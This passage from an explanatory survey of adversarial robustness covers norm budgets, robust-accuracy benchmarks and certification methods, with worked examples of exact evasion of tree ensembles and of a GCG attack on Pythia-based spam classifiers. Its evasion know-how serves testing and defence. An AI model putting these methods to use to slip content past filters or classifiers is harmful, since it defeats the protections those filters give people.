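A network trained against one norm may have little protection against another. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, tested 20 robust CIFAR-10 networks under several norms. The table shows the robust accuracy of five of them against AutoAttack. The first two are the most comparable, because the same researchers trained them, both using the ResNet-18 architecture.

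| Norm used in training | l_1, budget 12 | l_2, budget 0.5 | l_∞, budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| l_∞ (ResNet-18) | 5.3% | 65.7% | 57.6% |
| l_2 (ResNet-18) | 43.1% | 77.1% | 44.1% |
| l_∞ (published in 2024) | 10.3% | 70.9% | 67.8% |
| l_1 | 52.0% | 62.2% | 35.5% |
| l_1, l_2 and l_∞ | 41.3% | 58.9% | 35.5% |

Training against l_∞ attacks gives almost no protection against l_1 attacks. An l_1 budget of 12 lets the attacker change a dozen colour values from one end of the range to the other, while l_∞ training never changes a value by more than 8/255, about a thirtieth of the range. An l_2 budget of 0.5 lets the attacker change a single value by half the range, so training against l_2 attacks exposes the network to some concentrated changes. Two other networks, trained to withstand arbitrary changes to up to 120 pixels, had almost no robustness under any of the three norms in the table.

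It is possible to convert a budget from one norm to another, but the conversion is too loose to be much help. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) uses the standard inequality

‖δ‖_∞ ≤ ‖δ‖_2 ≤ √d ‖δ‖_∞

where d is the number of features. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so √d is about 55. An l_∞ budget of 8/255 therefore allows changes with an l_2 length of up to 1.74, more than three times the l_2 budget in the table.

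Developers can train against several norms at once, but the network in the last row does worse under each norm than the best specialist. It dates from 2020, so later progress may explain some of the difference. An attacker who can choose the norm for each image does at least as well as one restricted to a single norm. Accuracy against that attacker therefore can't exceed the lowest figure in the row, as *S2O* (2026) notes. *S2O* adds a penalty based on the statistics of the network's weights to an existing multi-norm method, and reports the best accuracy so far against this attacker for two sets of budgets.

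### What more data and compute have achieved

The attack uses most of the compute in adversarial training. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that with 10 attack steps, each training step takes about nine times as much compute as an ordinary one. *Generalist++* cut the attack to 3 steps in its ImageNet tests to save compute.

Robust accuracy rises with training compute, but slowly. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found that it follows a power law, with much smaller gains than in ordinary training. Using synthetic images from a generative model increased the gains from added compute. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best CIFAR-10 network on 300 million synthetic images, compared with 50,000 images in the original training set. The network raised the record for robust accuracy by 3 points, to 74 percent, and its training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic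 operations.

They also fitted a formula for how the loss depends on network size and the amount and quality of the data. It predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90 percent, about the same as their estimate of human accuracy on the attacked images. Reaching that level with the same methods would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many as their record network needed. Better algorithms could change this forecast, but more computation alone clearly won't be enough.

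Starting from a network that someone else has trained saves compute. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* compares 1,440 ways of adapting such networks to new tasks. The networks were trained against l_∞ attacks and tested on those attacks, attacks in other norms, and ordinary image corruption. When compute was limited, starting from an adversarially trained network worked best. With more compute, starting from a network trained normally on a large labelled dataset often worked better, and adversarial pretraining had limited benefit for larger architectures. The largest networks tested had only about 90 million parameters, so these findings may not hold for much larger ones.

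Some of the evidence that size itself makes models more robust has little bearing on evasion. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that each tenfold increase in the number of parameters lowers the attack success rate by about 13 points, but its "attacks" were random changes, masks placed over the image, and standard collections of damaged or unusual pictures. None of these involved searching for an input that a particular network would get wrong.

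*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) applies adversarial training to spam classifiers built on Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes. The target was to reduce the success rate of GCG, a gradient-guided attack on text, to 10 percent or less without losing more than 2 percentage points of accuracy on unattacked messages. Larger models needed fewer examples to improve, but each round of training took more compute. The strength of the attack used in training mattered at every size. None of the models reached the target after training against RandomToken, a weaker attack.

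## How the size of the budget limits the attack

A robust accuracy of 74 percent on CIFAR-10 applies only to a specific budget, in this case a change of up to 8/255 in each colour value. An attacker with a budget of zero can't change the input at all, while an attacker with an unlimited budget can replace it with a completely different input. Between these extremes, the success rate depends on how the minimal adversarial cost (MAC) varies across inputs.

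### The success curve

Since evasion within a budget B is possible exactly when the input's MAC is at most B, the best possible success rate is

F(B) = the share of inputs whose MAC is at most B

F is the cumulative distribution function of the MACs, so robust accuracy at budget B is 1 − F(B). An input that the classifier already mislabels has a MAC of 0, so F(0) is the ordinary error rate.

Suppose that ten spam messages have these MACs, counted in changed words:

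0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 9, 16

The first message gets through unchanged, so the success rate starts at 10 percent. It rises to 40 percent with a budget of 2 words, to 60 percent with 5, and to 100 percent with 16. The area under the robust accuracy curve equals the average MAC, which is 5 words here.

Comparing classifiers at a single budget can be misleading. Suppose a second filter has a MAC of 4 for all ten messages. With a budget of 3 words, the attacker gets half of the messages past the first filter and none past the second. With a budget of 4, the attacker gets 60 percent past the first filter and all of them past the second. Cinà and colleagues point out that success rates are just as sensitive to the budget when testers compare attacks, and that a full curve gives more information than a single budget. They also warn against comparing classifiers by the area under the curve, because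 it depends partly on accuracy without an attack.

### Bounds from attacks and proofs

For most classifiers, nobody can calculate the MAC exactly. A successful attack gives only an upper bound on it. A certificate, a proof that no change within a stated budget alters the label, gives a lower bound. The table adds both bounds for the ten messages.

| Message | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
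|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest cost that a proof leaves open | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
| True MAC | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| Cost of the evasion an attack found | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 10 | 9 | none |

With a budget of 5, the attack succeeds on five of the ten messages, and the proofs rule out evasion for two. From these results alone, a tester would know that the best possible success rate is between 50 and 80 percent. The true rate is 60 percent. A stronger attack would raise the lower bound, and a better proof would lower the upper bound.

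The lower bound from proofs and the upper bound from attacks can be very close. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of classifiers tested under attack, includes a small CIFAR-10 network designed to make proofs easy. Its developers proved a robust accuracy of 32.24 percent at a budget of 8/255, and attacks reduced its accuracy to 32.64 percent. Only 40 of the 10,000 test images were therefore neither proved robust nor successfully attacked. But the network's accuracy without an attack is 44.73 percent, less than half that of an ordinary network. The most robust networks on the leaderboard have no comparable proof, so their scores are only upper bounds on their robust accuracy.

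### Exact evasion of tree ensembles

For some classifiers, a solver can find the exact MAC. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2016) does this for ensembles of decision trees. A decision tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold until it reaches a leaf, which holds a number. The ensemble adds up the numbers from all its trees. This total stays constant until a feature crosses a threshold, then jumps, so a gradient attack has no slope to follow.

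For example, suppose an ensemble labels an input malicious if its total is above 0, and has two trees:

- The first gives 2 if x_1 is at least 0.5, and −1 otherwise.
- The second gives 1 if x_2 is at least 0.7, 0 if it is between 0.3 and 0.7, and −2 if it is below 0.3.

The input (0.9, 0.8) has a total of 3. The thresholds divide the space into six rectangles, and the total is constant within each one, so the attacker needs to consider only the nearest point of each benign rectangle. Lowering x_1 to just under 0.5 brings the total to 0 with a change of 0.4. Lowering x_2 to just under 0.3 does the same with a change of 0.5, and the other benign rectangles are no nearer. The MAC under the l_1 norm is therefore 0.4, plus the tiny amount needed to cross the threshold.

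Checking every region is impossible for a real ensemble. With 784 pixels and a single threshold for each, the number of regions has 237 digits. Kantchelian and colleagues instead wrote the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, which has these parts:

1. Each threshold test has a variable that is 1 if the input passes. The values must be consistent, so an input with x_2 below 0.3 must also have x_2 below 0.7.
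2. Each leaf has a variable, and exactly one leaf in each tree is active. It must match the results of the tests that lead to it.
3. The values of the active leaves must add up to a total on the other side of the decision boundary.
4. The solver minimises the cost, which is a weighted sum of the test variables for l_0, l_1 and squared l_2. For l_∞, one extra variable stands for the largest change.

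The solver can discard large groups of regions if none of them could contain an evasion that changes the input less than the best one found so far. It may still take a very long time, since Kantchelian and colleagues proved that even finding any input with a given label is NP-complete for tree ensembles. In practice, the running times were acceptable for ensembles trained in the usual ways.

"Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers" tested seven classifiers that distinguish handwritten 2s from 6s, using 100 images that all seven labelled correctly. The two tree ensembles had error rates of 0.20 and 0.25 percent, compared with 1.5 percent for the linear classifiers, but the ensembles were the easiest to evade under all four norms. A support vector machine with a curved boundary seemed the hardest to evade, but gradient attacks and searches gave only upper bounds on the smallest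 change needed to evade it. The comparison between the tree ensembles and the linear classifiers is firmer because a solver found the exact smallest change for both.

Kantchelian and colleagues then hardened one of the ensembles by training it on images with up to 28 altered pixels. The hardened version seemed to require more pixel changes than any other classifier, but the solver had not finished after a day, so evasions that change fewer pixels may exist. Under the l_1, l_2 and l_∞ norms, the hardened version was easier to evade than the original. This result is certain, because any evasion the solver finds sets an upper limit on the smallest change needed.

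### Certificates from splitting the features

Developers can also design a classifier to be easier to certify. Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Partitioning for Robust Tree Ensembles and their Certification in Adversarial Scenarios*, did this for an l_0 budget, which lets the attacker change up to b features by any amount. Even b = 1 can be dangerous. The paper cites an attack that cut an image network's accuracy to 16 percent by changing one pixel per image.

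Their method trains the trees as follows:

1. Divide the features at random into 2b + 1 groups of roughly equal size.
2. Train one tree on each group.
3. Repeat this for r rounds with new random groups, then let all r(2b + 1) trees vote.

Each feature belongs to only one group per round, so an attacker who changes b features can affect at most b of the 2b + 1 trees in that round. Most trees will therefore vote as they did before.

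This doesn't guarantee the right label, because some of the unaffected trees may have been wrong already. With b = 2 and r = 3, there are 15 trees, and the attacker can affect up to six. If 13 trees were right before the attack, only seven correct votes may remain, one short of a majority.

Looking at the particular input can give a better bound. Changing a feature affects a tree only if the tree tests that feature on the input's path. Suppose one feature appears on the paths of three correct trees, and no other appears on more than two. Changing any two features can then overturn at most five of the 13 correct votes, so at least eight remain and the label cannot change. Calzavara and colleagues base their certificates on this kind of count. The count is conservative because it assumes that every tree the attacker can reach will give the wrong label.

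The count is much faster than trying every attack. With 100 features and ten thresholds for each, a brute-force check must try about 600,000 altered inputs if b = 2 and about 57 billion if b = 4. A larger budget also weakens the classifier, because each tree has fewer features to learn from. With 100 features, each tree gets 20 if b = 2 and four or five if b = 10.

### Certificates from random noise

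Exact solvers are too slow for large image networks, but randomised smoothing can certify these by adding noise to the input. The operator makes many copies of an image, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and takes the label that the network gives most often. Suppose the network gives that label to a noisy copy with probability at least p, where p is more than one half. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that no change with an l_2 length below

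R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the most common label. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normal random variable stays below with probability p.

If the decision boundary is flat and the image is a distance d from it, a noisy copy stays on the same side with probability Φ(d/σ). Setting this equal to p, the share of noisy copies to which the network gives the same label, and solving for d gives d = σ × Φ⁻¹(p), which is the radius R. The theorem shows that, for the same p, no other shape of boundary lets the attacker succeed with a smaller change.

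For example, if σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, then Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and the radius is 0.58. This covers the usual l_2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. If p falls to 0.9, the radius is only 0.32. A larger σ increases the radius for a given p, but it makes the copies harder to recognise, which tends to lower p.

The operator can only estimate p from a sample, so the certificate comes with a confidence level. Even if all 1,000 noisy copies receive the same label, the lower bound on p at 99.9 percent confidence is only 0.993, which gives a radius of 0.62. If all 100,000 copies agree in a larger sample, the radius rises to 0.95.

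The certificate is also much weaker for l_∞ budgets. On CIFAR-10, the l_2 length of a change can be about 55 times its l_∞ size, so an l_2 radius of 0.58 covers l_∞ changes only up to 2.7/255, a third of the usual budget.

### Robust accuracy in 2026

The table shows the most robust networks on the RobustBench leaderboard. The figures in the first row come from the leaderboard itself, and the rest come from Bunzel's July 2026 survey. The last column gives the best accuracy Bunzel found for any ordinary network.

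| Images and budget | Robust network, no attack | Robust network, under attack | Best ordinary network, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l_∞ 8/255 | 93.7% | 73.7% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, l_2 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% |
| ImageNet, l_∞ 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

Undefended networks do far worse under attack than defended ones. RobustBench lists an undefended network whose accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 94.78 percent on unaltered images to 0.0 percent under attack with a budget of 8/255. Carlini and Wagner's attack on an undefended ImageNet network needed a budget of only 1/255 to succeed.

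Robust accuracy is higher in the second row partly because the budget is smaller. An l_2 change of 0.5, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, moves each colour value by only 2.3/255.

At 8/255, the best score on the leaderboard rose from 44.0 percent for Mądry and colleagues' 2018 network to 73.7 percent for Bartoldson and colleagues' 2024 network. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists the 2024 network first. Bunzel found no networks on the leaderboard from after 2024, so the unchanged top score doesn't prove that progress has stopped. The leaderboard may also miss strong results. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reports 71.0 percent robust accuracy on ImageNet under l_∞ attacks after training on about a billion images, 9 points above the best entry in Bunzel's survey.

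### How weak tests inflate robustness

A weak attack misses evasions, so it makes a classifier look more robust than it is. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists results for four robust ImageNet networks under two attacks, projected gradient descent with 100 steps and AutoAttack, each with a budget of 4/255.

| Network | No attack | Projected gradient descent | AutoAttack |
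|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 46.5% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B | 74.7% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 61.7% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 63.9% | 62.3% |

Even with 100 steps, the simpler attack overstates robust accuracy by 1.6 to 4.3 points. The error is largest for the least robust network, so a tester who used only this attack would also underestimate the differences between networks.

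AutoAttack can also miss evasions. RobustBench flags entries for which AutoAttack's result may be unreliable and records results from stronger attacks, including some adapted to the particular defence. The CIFAR-10 results below all use a budget of about 8/255.

| Defence | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Accuracy under the best known attack |
|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, added to Bartoldson and colleagues' network | 75.28% | 73.10% |
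| MeanSparse, added to another robust network | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE block, added to a robust network | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| k-winners-take-all | 18.50% | 7.40% |

MeanSparse removes small variations in a network's internal values, which leaves flat regions where the gradient is zero. The stronger attack leaves this step out of the gradient calculation and lowers the first network's score by about 2 points, which moves it from first place to second. Bunzel's survey uses only AutoAttack results, so it still ranks that network first. The most robust networks for the other two budgets also use MeanSparse, so their true robust accuracy may be a few points lower than the 87.3 and 62.1 percent in the earlier table.

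Faulty software has the same effect as a weak attack. Many libraries return the last point an attack reached, while the test software that Cinà and colleagues built keeps the best one. In the two-pixel example of projected gradient descent, the third step brought the score down to 0.425, below the threshold of 0.45. A fourth step of the same size would move the second pixel back to 0.50 and raise the score to 0.50. A library that ran four steps and checked only the last point would report that the attack had failed.

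Cinà and colleagues also found that some attacks crashed under certain conditions and that some libraries did not let testers set a different budget for each input. Comparisons between attacks can also be unfair if one attack restarts many times or tunes its settings while another runs only once. These problems matter more as governments begin to regulate robustness. Cinà and colleagues note that the European AI Act sets robustness requirements for high-risk systems, and a developer could appear to meet such a requirement by testing with a poor attack.

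Small test sets add an error that can go in either direction. Reznik and colleagues' figures come from 1,000 images, which gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points for a network that scores 62 percent. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* uses a quarter of the CIFAR-10 test images and leaves out one of AutoAttack's four attacks to save computing time. Its accuracies are about 0.5 percentage points higher than those on the leaderboard.

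### Harmless changes outside the budget

Even a perfect test covers only the changes that the budget allows. Chen and Liu mention other ways to alter an image without changing what it shows: rotating it, moving an object and changing the colours. These changes can be very large in any l_p norm.

Suppose the left half of a CIFAR-10 image is black and the right half is white. Moving the picture one pixel to the right turns a column of 32 pixels from white to black. Each pixel has three colour values, so 96 values change from 1 to 0. The change has an l_∞ size of 1, about 32 times the usual l_∞ budget, and an l_2 size of √96, or about 9.8, nearly 20 times the usual l_2 budget. A person would hardly notice the difference, but a certificate for either budget would not cover it.

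Raising the budget to include such changes doesn't solve the problem. If every pixel value lies between 0 and 1, an l_∞ budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn any image into the same uniform grey. No classifier can label that grey image correctly for every original, so a budget of 0.5 is useless as a test, and problems can start at much smaller budgets.

### When the true label changes

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for small changes that alter what a person sees but not the classifier's label. In one case, they turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. Kantchelian and colleagues had assumed that changing 28 pixels could not turn a 2 into a 6. Both may be right, because a 3 looks more like a 5 than a 2 looks like a 6. But a pixel budget too small to turn one digit into another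 may be large enough for a different pair.

The researchers searched for such changes automatically by comparing each digit with training images of other digits. They shifted and rotated these images slightly to find the closest match, then altered the original to resemble it. They also made some images by hand. They counted a change as successful if more than 70 percent of the people who labelled the result agreed on a new digit.

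| Type of change | Share of images given a new label by people |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| l_0, automatic | 55% |
| l_∞ 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| l_∞ 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| l_∞ 0.4, automatic | 37% |
| l_∞ 0.4, by hand | 88% |

A network with a certified accuracy of 87 percent at an l_∞ budget of 0.4 agreed with people on 60 percent of the images altered automatically within that budget, and on 12 percent of those altered by hand. With ten digits to choose from, 12 percent is close to random guessing. The certificate was mathematically correct, since it guaranteed only that the network's label would stay the same, even if the altered image showed a different digit.

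The best budget for an image x would be just below

ε*(x) = the size of the smallest change that gives x a different true label

The size of the smallest change that alters the true label, ε*, varies between images. If ε* is 0.1 for one image and 0.5 for another, a budget of 0.3 is too large for the first and may be too small for the second. Even the right budget for a single image can exclude harmless changes larger than ε*, such as a one-pixel shift.

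A better measure of distance would solve this, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a perfect one is as hard as classification. If every image were closer, by some measure, to all the images with its own label than to any image with a different label, a developer could classify a new image perfectly by taking one example from each class and choosing the label of the nearest.

The budgets commonly used for photographs are mostly too small for an attack to change an image's true label. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple in an ImageNet photograph, which took a change with an l_2 length of 19. An l_∞ budget of 4/255 allows an l_2 length of at most about 6 in a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. On CIFAR-10, though, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that people correctly classify only about 90 percent of images attacked at 8/255, which suggests that some of these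 images no longer have a clear true label. A robust accuracy of 100 percent at that budget may therefore be neither possible nor desirable.

### What a norm budget is good for

Critics of norm budgets argue that realistic attacks can make large changes, and that some small changes are impossible in practice. Tong and colleagues made both points about malware, and both apply to images too. A person who uploads a banned photograph can crop it, rotate it or add a border, all of which are large changes. Someone walking past a security camera can't set the value of each pixel, so they may be unable to make a small change that would fool the classifier.

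The main argument for norm budgets is that they make a precise test possible. The broadest definition of an adversarial example is any input designed to make a classifier give the wrong answer. Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge that this definition is hard to work with because someone has to decide the right answer for each new input. With a small norm budget, testers can assume that the original label still applies and let a computer check millions of altered images. Researchers can also compare defences published years apart, as Bunzel did, and prove results that they couldn't prove without an exact set of permitted changes.

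This argument justifies using norm budgets to compare methods, but an operator with a particular attacker in mind would still learn more from a test based on that attacker's costs and limits.

A norm test could still be useful more broadly if networks that pass it also classify images more like people do. Reznik and colleagues tested this with 1,008 computer-generated images, each designed so that two robust ImageNet networks would confidently give it different labels. Ten people then chose between the two labels. Each network agreed with people about half the time, but a pair of networks always averages 50 percent in this design because each choice matches exactly one of them. The more informative results are that none of the four networks did clearly better than the others, and that the majority view of the other participants predicted a person's choice about 86 percent of the time.

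Seventeen other robust networks provide a fairer comparison because they played no part in designing the images. Their answers matched people's 67.3 percent of the time on average. That is better than the 50 percent expected from random guessing, but well below the 81.3 percent of the time that people agreed with one another.
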